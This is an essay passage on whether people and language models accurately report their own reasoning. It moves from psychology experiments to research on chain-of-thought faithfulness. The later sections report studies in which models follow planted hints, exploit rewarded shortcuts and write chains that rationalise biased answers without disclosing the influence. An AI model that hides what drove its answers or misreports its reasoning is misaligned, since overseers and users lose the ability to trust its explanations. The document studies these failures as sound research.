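Lucas argues that thinking about hidden sides mostly served to confirm choices people had already made. She follows Evans's theory that quick, unconscious processes determine which cards seem relevant. People then deliberately look for a justification and stop at the first one that is good enough. On this theory, "not" makes little difference to which cards seem relevant because it doesn't change what a sentence is about. For example, "I did not go shopping" is still about shopping.

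But students may have said more about the hidden sides of the cards they chose because thinking about those sides led to the choice. The second experiment, in which another 30 students had to say yes or no to every card, gives this reading some support. The average number of mentions of the hidden side rose from 0.16 to 0.37 for rejected cards and fell to 0.67 for chosen cards. Lucas had expected students to think no more about the hidden sides of rejected cards than before, since a card that seems irrelevant needs no justification. Students still said more about the hidden sides of chosen cards, but some evidently considered a card's hidden side before rejecting it.

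Other experiments also suggest that deliberate thought can affect which cards people choose. Feeney and Handley (2000) gave some people a second rule, "if L then 3", alongside "if A then 3". These people chose the 3 less often, apparently because they realised that it might have an L on the back. Roberts and Newton (2001) allowed people only two seconds per card, and found slightly more matching than when there was no time limit. Matching probably explains many choices, but these results count against the view that the reasoning people report never affects their choices.

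### Rejecting one's own argument

People may also argue for an answer without examining their argument closely. Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues, including Johansson and Hall from the choice-blindness experiments, tested this in 2016. Participants solved reasoning problems and wrote an argument for each answer. They then evaluated answers and arguments presented as other people's, but one of the arguments was their own. More than half of those who did not recognise it rejected the argument they had given a few minutes earlier, and they were more likely to reject it if their original answer was wrong.

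This shows that people can sincerely offer an argument without having checked it as carefully as they would check another person's. They could therefore fail to notice that an argument they produced after choosing an answer doesn't support that answer. It doesn't show that anyone misdescribed her reasoning, since the reasoning may have been as bad as the argument.

### Bread, soup and salad

As with Ana's sister, the mistake may be in the reasoning rather than in the account of it. *Against Logical Form* (Johnson-Laird, 2010) gives an example from a restaurant menu: "You have the bread, or else you have the soup or else the salad." Nearly everyone says that if you have the bread, you can't also have both the soup and the salad.

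Johnson-Laird takes "or else" to mean that one side is true and the other false. The first "or else" separates "you have the bread" from "you have the soup or else the salad". If you have the bread, the second part must be false. There are four possibilities to check:

| Soup | Salad | "The soup or else the salad" | Allowed with the bread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | false | yes |
| yes | no | true | no |
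| no | yes | true | no |
| yes | yes | false | yes |

So if you have the bread, you may have both the soup and the salad or neither, but not just one. Johnson-Laird calls such mistakes illusory inferences. He thinks people make this one because they represent what would make a statement true and neglect what would make it false. They think of having the bread alone, the soup alone or the salad alone, and overlook having all three.

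The diners may have taken the sentence to mean "choose one of these three", as it normally would on a menu, and on that reading their answer is right. Johnson-Laird cannot easily dismiss this defence, because he argues that the logical form of a sentence depends on its context and on what people know. The example is clearer evidence of a mistake if people have agreed to read "or else" as he does.

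Suppose a diner has agreed to this, answers no, and explains, "I thought of having the bread, the soup or the salad, and none of those was having all of them." If Johnson-Laird is right about the cause of the illusion, she has described her reasoning accurately, though the reasoning was bad. If she said instead that she had gone through every possibility and found none that allowed all three, she would also be wrong about how she reasoned.

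### Responding to logic without being able to explain it

Conversely, people can register some of a problem's logic without being able to put it into words. The psychologist Wim De Neys has argued that people have "logical intuitions". His evidence comes from problems in which the logically correct answer conflicts with one that seems obvious or believable. People who answer such a problem wrongly tend to be slower and less confident than when they solve a version without the conflict. They may feel that something is not quite right but be unable to say what.

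This fits Handley and colleagues' finding that validity can interfere with judgments of believability. A person in this position is like the volunteers who ticked "intuition" after judging strings of letters. She may be right to doubt her answer without knowing why. But her loss of confidence doesn't show that she has detected validity itself. She could be responding to another feature that usually accompanies validity, such as a conclusion that repeats words from the premises in a familiar order.

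### Rules for logical forms, or models of possibilities

To say whether someone has misdescribed the rule she used, we need to know whether people use logical rules. In their theories of mental logic, Lance Rips and, separately, Martin Braine and David O'Brien argue that they do. Suppose someone learns that either the government subsidised the bank or the bank went broke, and that the bank didn't go broke. On these theories, her mind extracts the form "A or B; not B", applies an unconscious rule that yields A, and puts the content back to get "the government subsidised the bank". Harder problems take several such steps.

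Johnson-Laird argues that people instead build mental models of the possibilities compatible with what they have been told. They accept a conclusion as valid if it is true in every model they have built. For example, Ana might believe that if the platform is empty, then the train is cancelled. On this theory, she pictures an empty platform and a cancelled train, and remembers that there are other possibilities. When she sees that the platform is empty, she rules out the others and concludes that the train is cancelled.

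Suppose instead that she learns the train is running. It follows that the platform is not empty, by the rule logicians call modus tollens (if P then Q; not Q; so not P). But her one detailed model doesn't include a running train, so she has to work out all the possibilities:

1. The platform is empty and the train is cancelled.
2. The platform is not empty and the train is cancelled.
3. The platform is not empty and the train is running.

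Only the third fits what she has learned. The extra work would explain why people find modus tollens harder than modus ponens. Supporters of mental logic can also explain the difference by supposing that the mind has a single rule for modus ponens but needs several steps for modus tollens.

Johnson-Laird's main objection to mental logic is that people respond differently to arguments that appear to have the same form. They tend to accept this argument: if there is a triangle, there isn't a circle; there is a circle; so there isn't a triangle. They are much less likely to accept this one: if she played a musical instrument, she did not play a flute; she did play a flute; so she played no musical instrument. Both appear to be modus tollens. On the model theory, people's knowledge that a flute is a musical instrument stops them from constructing a possibility in which she plays a flute but no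 instrument.

A defender of mental logic could reply that people add "if she played a flute, she played a musical instrument" as an unstated premise. Johnson-Laird answers that the original premises are still there, so the rule for modus tollens still leads to the unwanted conclusion. To prevent this, the mind would have to notice that the premises now contradict one another, and he thinks theories of mental logic have no simple explanation of how it does so. Someone might still fill that gap, since a mind could check premises against what it knows before it applies any rules.

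In another experiment, 100 Italian high school graduates considered premises of the form "A or B; not B" and had to choose between the conclusions "A" and "not A". When the content was neutral, they chose "A" 75 per cent of the time. This rose to 81 per cent when their knowledge ruled out A and B both being true, as in "Pat is in Norway or she is in Rio". It fell to 54 per cent, about what guessing would produce, for arguments such as "Pat is in Rio or she is in Brazil; Pat is not in Brazil; so Pat is in Rio". If they had used a rule that depended only on the words "or" and "not", the content would not have affected their answers.

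The two theories also differ on how hard some problems should be. "A or B, but not both" allows two possibilities, while "A or B, or both" allows three, so the model theory predicts that the first will be easier to reason with. Rips's theory defines the first partly in terms of the second, so it predicts that the first will be harder. Experiments have favoured the model theory. Johnson-Laird admits that someone could devise new rules to fit these results. He regards this flexibility as a weakness of the formal approach, whereas his own theory would be refuted if problems that require several models were easier than similar ones that require only one.

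Supporters of mental logic can point to Reverberi and colleagues' experiment with flashed premises. Johnson-Laird also grants that formal rules can explain many of the inferences in his experiments, assuming people have already identified the logical form. His evidence makes it unlikely that people apply rules directly to the wording of sentences, but it doesn't rule out that they follow a rule for an easy step such as modus ponens and imagine possibilities for harder problems.

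### What "I used modus ponens" would mean

Suppose Ana, who has taken a logic course, tells her friend that she inferred the cancellation from the empty platform by modus ponens. If theories of mental logic are right, her mind may have matched her thoughts to the pattern "if P then Q; P" and applied a rule that produced Q, in which case her statement would correctly describe the process. But because such rules work unconsciously, she would probably have identified the rule by looking at her premises and conclusion, as her logic teacher could have done.

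That method can mislead her. Suppose she learns the train is running, concludes that the platform is not empty, and says she used modus tollens. Her mind may have no such rule. She may instead have supposed that the platform was empty, inferred by modus ponens that the train was cancelled, found that this contradicted what she had learned, and rejected the supposition. She would then be right about her premises and conclusion but wrong about the rule she used.

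If Johnson-Laird is right, "I used modus ponens" misdescribes how Ana reasoned, even though her argument is a case of modus ponens. On his theory, she reached her conclusion by considering possibilities, and no step depended on the form "if P then Q". Anyone who claimed to have applied a formal rule in everyday reasoning would be making the same mistake, but few people make such claims. If Ana said only, "The platform was empty, so I thought the train must be cancelled", she could be right on either theory.

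Under the model theory, she could still be wrong about other things, such as which possibilities she had considered. She might say she had allowed for the railway moving her train to another platform, when she had only pictured a cancelled train and an empty platform. Her friend could not discover this by checking whether her stated argument was valid, but he could ask her what else might explain the empty platform and see whether the question surprised her.

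## What it means for a language model's stated reasoning to be faithful

Ana explains her reasoning to her friend after she has reached her conclusion, so the explanation can't have helped her reach it. But a language model writes its chain of thought before its answer, so the same text can be both part of the reasoning and an account of it.

### Computation, report and justification

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked to find the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. A typical chain of thought squares these to get 25 and 144, adds them to get 169, takes the square root to get 13, and adds 5, 12 and 13 to get 30.

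The lines of reasoning a model writes are part of its computation if later tokens depend on them, as when the model gets 30 by adding another number to the 13 it has already written. A line fails in this role only if it makes a worse answer more likely, and private symbols could work as well as English.

Read as a report, the model's written steps describe how it reached 30. That description is false if the model instead recognised a textbook triangle and recalled the answer, even though the arithmetic is right.

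As a justification, the written steps give the reader grounds for believing that the perimeter is 30. They fail if a line is false or doesn't follow from the earlier ones, regardless of how the model reached its answer. Models sometimes write that the longest side is 16 and then, without comment, add 13 instead. This is a bad justification of a correct answer, and also a poor report of the computation, because a computation that used 16 would have ended at 33.

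An explanation requested after the answer can only report how the model reached the answer or justify it. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the digits and carrying, although they had found that memorised approximate sums also played a part. This is evidence about explanations given after the answer, though Barez and colleagues list it among the failures of chains of thought. A chain of thought written before the answer might have changed how the model did the sum.

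Engineers can also design a model so that reporting a computation is separate from carrying it out. In a looped language model, the same block of layers processes its own output several times before the model produces a token. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) treats any text decoded from the intermediate states as only a readout, since the answer depends on the states and not on the text. Such text could still report on the computation.

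### Whether a chain of thought is a self-report

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, think it is a mistake to read a model's chain of thought as a description of its computation. They compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, who loses all memory of her work every ten seconds. In each interval she can read the board and add one word. She would write whatever she needed to continue, perhaps in her own abbreviations, and might leave out how she got there, so a visitor could easily misread the board.

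A model is in a similar position, because only the text carries information from one pass to the next. (Programs usually store the activations for earlier tokens, but this just saves them from computing the same numbers again.)

Levy and colleagues also describe a program that computes the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. It gets each new number by multiplying the earlier ones in pairs, first with last and so on, and adding the products, so 42 is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. The program needs the list 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 to reach 42, but the list doesn't explain the result because it omits the multiplying and adding. Another program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 from every number it reads. Its list would begin 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, which would work just as well but mislead anyone who took those for the numbers used in the calculation. Levy and colleagues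 suggest that, in a reasoning chain, "I need to reconsider this approach" might likewise serve a function unrelated to its meaning.

These examples show that a chain of thought can help a model reach an answer without reporting how the model reached it, but they don't rule out a chain that does both. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 on paper writes down 315, the product of 7 and 45, because she needs it for the next step, and an onlooker who sees it still learns something true about her method. Levy and colleagues leave open whether training on human writing leads models to use words in roughly their ordinary sense. If it does, readers may often be able to learn about a model's method from its chain in the same way.

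One could also hold that a chain of thought is about the problem and gives the support for its conclusion. The arithmetic in the example is about triangles and numbers, not the model. On this view, a chain that leaves out something that influenced the model is wrong only if the reasons it gives are bad. The model resembles Swati, who took a question about her stockings as a request for a good reason to choose them.

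In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) instead treat a faithful chain of thought as a kind of self-description, which should match the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues likewise hold that when a chain of thought rationalises a biased answer, it "asserts a decision process that is not the operative one".

Each side is right about some sentences. "5² + 12² = 169" isn't about the model. But *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" and then gave an answer that depended on a hint. That statement is false even if the chain is called a justification.

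Many people rely on chains of thought as reports anyway. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used chains of thought. In 217 of them, including 14 of the 35 on medical AI, the methods or safety arguments depended on the chain reflecting the model's computation. We can ask whether this reliance is justified without deciding whether a model can assert anything, just as we can ask whether the screen at the parcel depot responds to the labels.

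### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, define faithfulness by the route that information takes from the prompt, P, to the answer, A. In faithful reasoning, whatever in the prompt affects the answer does so through the chain, C, along the path P → C → A. In unfaithful reasoning, some of it takes a short cut, P → A. They set three requirements:

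- Sufficiency: the chain settles the answer. In symbols, H(A | C) is low. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when the answer is certain and 1 bit when two answers are equally likely.
- Completeness: for someone who knows the chain, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer. In symbols, I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
- Necessity: the answer depends causally on the chain, so changing the chain can change the answer.

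Nobody can establish necessity just by reading transcripts, because it takes an experiment on the chain. Suppose a model writes correct chains for two problems about right-angled triangles. In the first, the shorter sides are 5 and 12 and the perimeter is 30. In the second, they are 39 and 80 and the perimeter is 208. All the probabilities in this table are invented:

| What the model can use when it answers | Probability of 30 (sides 5 and 12) | Probability of 208 (sides 39 and 80) |
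|---|---|---|
| The problem and the chain | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| The chain alone | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| The problem alone | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| The problem and a chain that gives the third side as 14 or 90 | 0.96 | 0.03 |

Both chains are sufficient, since each on its own makes the right answer almost certain. Both also look complete, since adding the problem hardly changes the probabilities. But only the second is necessary. In the first problem, the model would have answered 30 without a chain, and it still answers 30 when the altered chain implies 31. The original chain is correct, but it played almost no part in the answer.

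Jia and colleagues measure such differences with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are the same. If we treat all wrong answers as a single answer, removing the chain produces a divergence of about 0.003 bits in the first problem and 3 bits in the second.

Altering a model's chain of thought tests whether the model uses it when it is there. Removing the chain tests whether the model could have managed without it, but a model can use a chain it doesn't need. Ana, for example, inferred from the platform that her train was cancelled, although the snow would have been enough for her to conclude this.

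Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, tests faithfulness only by removing the chain of reasoning. He counts a chain as faithful only if the model gives a different answer when he asks for the final number with no explanation. On 100 school arithmetic problems, four models scored between 0.26 and 0.54 with one chain per problem. This test can mark a chain as unfaithful because the problem was easy enough to solve without it, or as faithful because the chain led the model to a wrong answer. When Mehta sampled five chains per problem, the score for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 0.27 to 0.89. Sampling more chains shouldn't change how any one of them works, so it is unclear what the scores measure.

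Jia and colleagues also found a problem with measuring faithfulness by removing the chain of reasoning. They compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. A panel of other models judged that the hint's influence was acknowledged in 89.4 per cent of the first model's chains and 54.3 per cent of the second's. But removing the chain made less difference to the first model's answers, so it was ranked as less faithful by this measure. Measures of how strongly the answer responds to small changes in the prompt or the chain ranked the two models correctly, but with only two models, a useless measure would do so half the time.

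The definition also has a gap. Suppose a hint in favour of option B biases every step of a model's reasoning, the chain never mentions the hint, and the model takes its answer from the end of the chain. The chain is still sufficient, complete and necessary, because the hint's influence passes through it. So the three requirements are better suited to testing a chain's role in the computation than its accuracy as a report.

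Barez and colleagues come closer to the idea of a report when they call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate to one another. They also list soundness, meaning correct reasoning by the usual standards, though they acknowledge that a model may actually have reasoned badly. Soundness belongs to justification, since an invalid inference can still be described faithfully, as Ana's sister did with hers.

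### Planting a hint

To find out whether chains leave out important influences, researchers add an influence of their own, as Nisbett and Wilson did when they had students memorise "ocean–moon". Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, sets out the method:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Give it the same question with a hint that favours a particular wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
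3. Keep the case only if the answer has changed to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the chain acknowledges the hint.

The rate of acknowledgment is the share of the kept cases in which the model's stated reasoning acknowledges the hint. A model whose answers vary between two options could switch to B by chance, and its reasoning would then be accurate in leaving out the hint. But recording the model's answer to each question without the hint removes many cases in which the hint made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson couldn't make this comparison for individual students.

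The method goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023). According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team rearranged the options in a prompt so that the correct choice was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when the answer there was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent across a set of tasks. The chains of thought contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers but never mentioned the order of the options. The shoppers in the stocking study likewise gave other reasons for choices that position had influenced.

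Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) used six kinds of hint to test reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of reasoning before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints that had changed its answers about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's about 39 per cent. Young reports that the chains that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length wasn't a sign that a chain was faithful. In some experiments, Chen and colleagues rewarded models for answers they could get by exploiting a hint. The models learned to exploit it, but their reasoning mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the time.

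Training a model to reason at length seems to make its stated reasoning more faithful. James Chua and Owain Evans found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) that models without this training rarely mentioned a hint, while most reasoning models did so more often, with large differences between kinds of hint. Barez and colleagues report Chua and Evans's figures for two models from the same developer as 59 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 7 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.

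Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint, and found 10,276 cases in which a model switched its answer to the hinted option. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases, ranging from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size hardly predicted this rate. Two DeepSeek models differed by 15 percentage points and two Qwen models by 12, so these rates are a poor guide to models released since the middle of 2026, even those from the same developers.

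The rates also depend on how the chains are judged. Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether each chain relied on the hint to reach its answer. His second method accepted any chain that matched certain phrases and sent the rest to three other models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, by the main judge (%) | Acknowledged, by the second method (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
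| A professor believes this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| A tag in the question contains this answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone got this answer from a stolen key | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The large gap for the professor probably reflects chains that mention his opinion and then present the argument for the same option as independent of it. A reader of such a chain learns that the hint was there but not that it decided the answer.

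For DeepSeek-R1, Young's figure is 74.8 per cent, almost twice the 39 per cent that Chen and colleagues found. To explain the gap, he points to his more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a looser standard for acknowledgment. It would be a mistake to quote any of these figures as a model's faithfulness without saying how the study measured it.

Young also found keywords connected with the hints in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and 0 per cent. He suggests that models suppress what they have recognised. The keywords may also be missing because a final answer is usually a short reply to the question, and nobody had asked what influenced it. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will rarely learn about the hint.

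### What silence about a hint shows

A chain that leaves out a hint may still be true in what it does say. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that much apparent unfaithfulness is just incompleteness. It reports an experiment in which researchers sampled many chains for each question and calculated how often at least one chain in a group of a given size was faithful. With the professor hint, the rate for one small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, rose to almost 90 per cent for groups of 16, while the other two models stayed below 50 per cent. For two other kinds of hint, larger groups made little difference.

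This is a weak reason to trust a chain. If every chain had an independent 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, about 90 per cent of groups of 16 would contain at least one that did. A reader normally sees only one chain, so it doesn't help her that the model might have written another that mentioned the hint.

A chain of thought that gives only the evidence is merely incomplete if the model weighed that evidence and the hint then settled its answer, but it is false as a report if the evidence played no part. The hint's absence from the chain doesn't show which happened. To find out, one would have to change the evidence, or the steps that discuss it, and see whether the answer changes.

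Another complaint is that planted hints are unnatural, since few users tell a model they have stolen the answer key. Young's hints also all favour wrong answers. He cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones, so results from misleading hints may not carry over to useful information.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithfulness without planting hints in the prompts. One of their methods was to ask the same question in two ways, such as whether A is less than B and whether B is greater than A. If a model consistently answers the two versions differently, the wording must have affected at least one answer, and a chain of thought that discusses only A and B omits that influence. They found unfaithful chains with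 these more natural prompts too, so strange prompts aren't the only cause.

Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank argue that many tests of faithfulness measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not whether its stated reasoning matches its inner workings. They are right about what the tests observe, but behaviour can still refute a causal claim. If a model's answer follows a hint whenever someone moves the hint, we can reject the claim that the hint had no effect without examining the model's inner workings. Behaviour is less useful for confirming that the model used the steps it stated.

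Barez and colleagues allow that chains may be more faithful on hard problems, because the model needs the written steps to solve them, as with the triangle with sides of 39 and 80. Many hint experiments use questions that a model can answer without much working, which is a good reason not to apply their rates to long calculations. But a model could need its chain to narrow four options down to two, and then choose between them because of a hint that the chain doesn't mention.

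### Predicting what a model would do

Another possible test of a chain of thought is whether it helps a reader predict the model's answer to a different question, which researchers call counterfactual simulation. For example, if the chain shows that the model based its answer on a professor's opinion in the prompt, the reader should expect a different answer if that opinion were removed.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use a second model as the reader. It sees a question containing a hint, along with the first model's chain of thought and answer, and predicts what the first model would answer without the hint. It also makes predictions without seeing the chain of thought, which serve as a comparison, as the observers' guesses did for Nisbett and Bellows.

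Simple accuracy would be misleading here because, if hints rarely change answers, a reader that always predicts no change will usually be right. Hase and Potts therefore multiply the share of influenced answers that the reader correctly identifies by the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly identifies, then take the square root. A reader that identifies 90 per cent of the influenced answers and 40 per cent of the uninfluenced ones scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6, while one that always predicts no change scores 0. A chain that attributes every answer to the hint will also score poorly.

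They then use the test for training:

1. Collect chains and check which ones let the reader predict correctly.
2. Have the model rewrite the failures, for instance by stating plainly that the hint influenced it, and keep the versions that pass.
3. Train the model to make the successful chains more likely and the failures less likely.
4. Repeat with new chains.

This training raised GPT-OSS-120B's score on hints by about 35 points. Telling the model how the test worked, or having it reason longer, helped less. The training is meant to increase disclosure, so a trained model may defer to professors as often as before.

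Hase and Potts also tried more varied changes, such as replacing "most" with "least" or asking about a different substance. They kept cases where the reader disagreed with the model about the right answer, so that the reader had to rely on the model's chain of thought. Training improved accuracy by only about 2 points in these cases. The gains on hints that argue for an option also did not extend to hints that argue against one. A model that had learned to report whatever influenced it should have done well on both tests. The model seems instead to have learned to mention a particular kind of influence, which is useful if that is the kind people worry about.

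Jia and colleagues trained models without rewarding any particular wording. They gave a small model arithmetic problems with a hint that was correct three-quarters of the time. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model followed the hint but seldom mentioned it. They also tried a method in which only the tokens in the chain of thought contribute directly to what the model learns, which discourages shortcuts from the prompt to the answer. With this method, the model mentioned the hint in its chain of thought much more often.

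To check whether these mentions mattered, they changed the hint's value either in the prompt or where the chain repeated it. After ordinary training, the answer depended increasingly on the value in the prompt. After most of the alternatives to it, the answer depended at least as much on the value in the chain. This test gives better evidence than a count of mentions, because it shows the model was using what it had written.

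They also trained a larger model on mathematics problems without hints, then tested it on problems with wrong hints. It followed the hints about as often as a model with ordinary training, but when it did, its chains showed signs of the hint about 90 per cent of the time. That figure includes implicit signs. If the hinted number alone counts as one, any chain that justifies the hinted answer will qualify, even if it never mentions the hint. Open acknowledgment of the hint is stronger evidence, and it became less common during ordinary training but held steady with the new method.

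## Written reasoning steps compared with the computation behind the answer

A hint experiment can show that a model's chain of thought omits an influence, but it tests only the influence that the experimenter planted. Researchers use two other methods to test whether the steps a model wrote match how it reached its answer. They alter or resample the text and see how the answer is affected, or they compare the text with the model's activations.

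### Cutting a chain short and putting mistakes in it

The first approach comes from Tamera Lanham and colleagues' *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). In a truncation test, the experimenter cuts off the chain of thought partway and has the model answer immediately. In a corruption test, the experimenter inserts a mistake into one step and lets the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have relied on the removed or altered steps.

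A model is asked for the perimeter of the earlier right-angled triangle, whose shorter sides are 39 and 80. It writes that their squares are 1,521 and 6,400, that these add up to 7,921, that the third side is therefore 89, and that the perimeter is 208. If the experimenter cuts the chain after 7,921 and the model still answers 208, it didn't need to write down 89, although it may have worked out 89 in its activations. If she changes 89 to 98 and the model answers 217, it used the number in the text. If it still answers 208, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored that step or may have detected the mistake and corrected it without comment.

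### How much one step changes the answer

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure the importance of a step without altering the text. They borrow a quantity called advantage from reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the problem together with the steps so far, and a is the next step. V(s) is the probability that the model will end with its original answer if it continues from s. Q(s, a) is the same probability once the model has also written step a. Du and colleagues estimate both probabilities by having the model continue 50 times from each point and counting how often it reaches its original answer.

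In one example, a model solving a competition geometry problem stopped twice to check its work. It first wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The first remark did not change the probability of the final answer, so its advantage was 0. The second looks no more useful than the first, but it uncovered a sign error and raised the probability from about 0.52 to about 0.94, an advantage of 0.42. Out of 50 continuations, about 47 would reach the answer instead of 26.

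Du and colleagues calculate that comparing two sets of 50 continuations can reliably detect only a change of about 28 percentage points or more, so smaller differences could easily be chance. They therefore pool the results from neighbouring steps when the probability seems not to change between them. They call a step consequential if it is at least 95 per cent certain to have changed the probability by more than 10 points. Such steps are rare, making up 1.8 per cent of the total for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that they ran with its long reasoning mode turned off.

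A step can have no advantage and still be necessary. Du and colleagues give the example of evaluating a logical expression part by part, and multiplying 17 by 45 is another. A reliable model that has reached 7 × 45 will write 315 in nearly every continuation, so V(s) is already close to 1 and writing 315 can't raise it. Yet if someone changed 315 to 351, the model might well answer 801 instead of 765. A corruption test can detect this reliance on the written number, but advantage only measures how much a step improves on what the model was likely to do anyway.

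Du and colleagues also measured how often the correct answer was already more likely than not at the first step and stayed that way throughout. For Qwen3-1.7B, this rose from 24 per cent of responses to 61 per cent when they turned on the long reasoning mode. Across three sizes of model without that mode, it rose from 25 to 39 per cent. They conclude that more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". But each continuation includes the rest of the reasoning, so a high probability at the first step may mean only that the model can be relied on to work the problem out. Similarly, someone who multiplies reliably on paper will almost certainly reach 765, but she doesn't know the answer before she starts.

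When the models answered wrongly, the wrong answer was likely from the start in only 1 to 3 per cent of responses without the long reasoning mode and 12.4 per cent with it. In wrong responses without the mode, the step that announced the answer was consequential more often than any other. Du and colleagues suggest that the model often made up its answer at the end. If so, the earlier steps look like an argument for the answer but did little to produce it. This is the fifth kind of mistake, in which the stated inference played no part.

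Du and colleagues also asked whether a reader could pick out the consequential steps. Other language models, acting as judges, did better than chance but still very badly. The best judge scored about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the measurements. Du and colleagues then trained models for the task and examined the 0.5 per cent of steps that these models ranked as most important. In responses with wrong answers, 55 to 60 per cent of the stronger models' picks were consequential. In responses with right answers, only 8 to 16 per cent were, although a perfect judge could have reached about 72 per cent. Part of the difference may arise because announcements of wrong answers are easy to spot.

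Readers here can't tell from the text what role each step played. Neither of the two self-checks in the geometry problem included a false statement about its importance. A reader who assumes that both mattered equally has made the mistake herself, though nothing in the text would have corrected her.

### Dependence that the steps do not show

A chain also has a structure, since each step is presented as following from certain earlier ones. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, compare this structure with what the model relies on. For each step, they identify a smallest set of earlier steps that, together with the problem, justifies it. They then estimate how much the model's probability of writing the step depends on that set, and how much additional dependence comes from everything else the model has written. Their measure of unfaithfulness is the second amount as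 a share of the total.

Suppose a model remarks that a triangle looks like one from a textbook, then calculates that the third side is 13 and the perimeter 30. The calculation doesn't need the remark. If the remark makes the model more likely to answer 30 even when the calculation is already written out, the model relies on something that the argument for 30 leaves out. This is a mistake of the first kind, about premises, and by itself it is an omission. The step would be a false report only if the model had written that it relied on the calculation alone.

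Liu and colleagues found that models tended to be less certain of their answers when this measure was high, but the measure had no consistent relation to whether the answers were correct. If a step has two separate justifications among the earlier steps, and the researchers list one while the model relies on the other, the measure may count a good reason as a hidden influence.

### Text written after the answer is available

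To separate a model that already has its answer from one that will reliably work it out, researchers have to stop it from reasoning further. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, did this with two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, on multiple-choice questions. At various points in each chain, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

- They had the model answer immediately, as in a truncation test.
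- They used a probe, a small program trained to predict the final answer from the activations so far.
- They gave the text so far to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked whether it indicated an answer yet.

On MMLU-Redux, a set of questions that mostly require recall, the first two methods were accurate from the beginning, while the model that read the text caught up only later. On the harder GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and mostly improved together. Boppana and colleagues measure this difference with a number that is 0 when the probe and the model reading the text improve at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, at 0.435 and 0.227.

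They also used the probe's confidence to decide when to stop the chain. This saved up to 80 per cent of the tokens on the easier questions and 30 per cent on the harder ones, with similar accuracy. Much of the text was evidently unnecessary for getting the answer right.

Boppana and colleagues call such text "performative". It may be like Ana's remarks about snow if she put them together only when the phone rang. But a model can use a chain of reasoning it doesn't need, so its answer might still come from the steps it goes on to write.

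The text isn't false just because it doesn't yet name an answer, but it would be false if the model wrote that it was undecided while its activations strongly favoured one option. The evidence on this point is fairly favourable to the models. They wrote that they had suddenly realised something, or needed to reconsider, almost only in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted considerably. But the results were inconsistent on whether the remark and the shift came at the same point in a response.

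### Information that a probe finds and information that a model uses

A successful probe shows that someone can decode the answer from the model's activations, but the model might not use the information the probe decodes.

The probe may also do some of the computation needed to extract the answer. Boppana and colleagues found that simple probes using the activations for a single token did little better than chance. Only a probe that combined activations from across the text succeeded. On Kirsh's process view, the answer was explicit for the combining probe but not for the simple ones. Neither result shows how easily the model's own layers could extract it.

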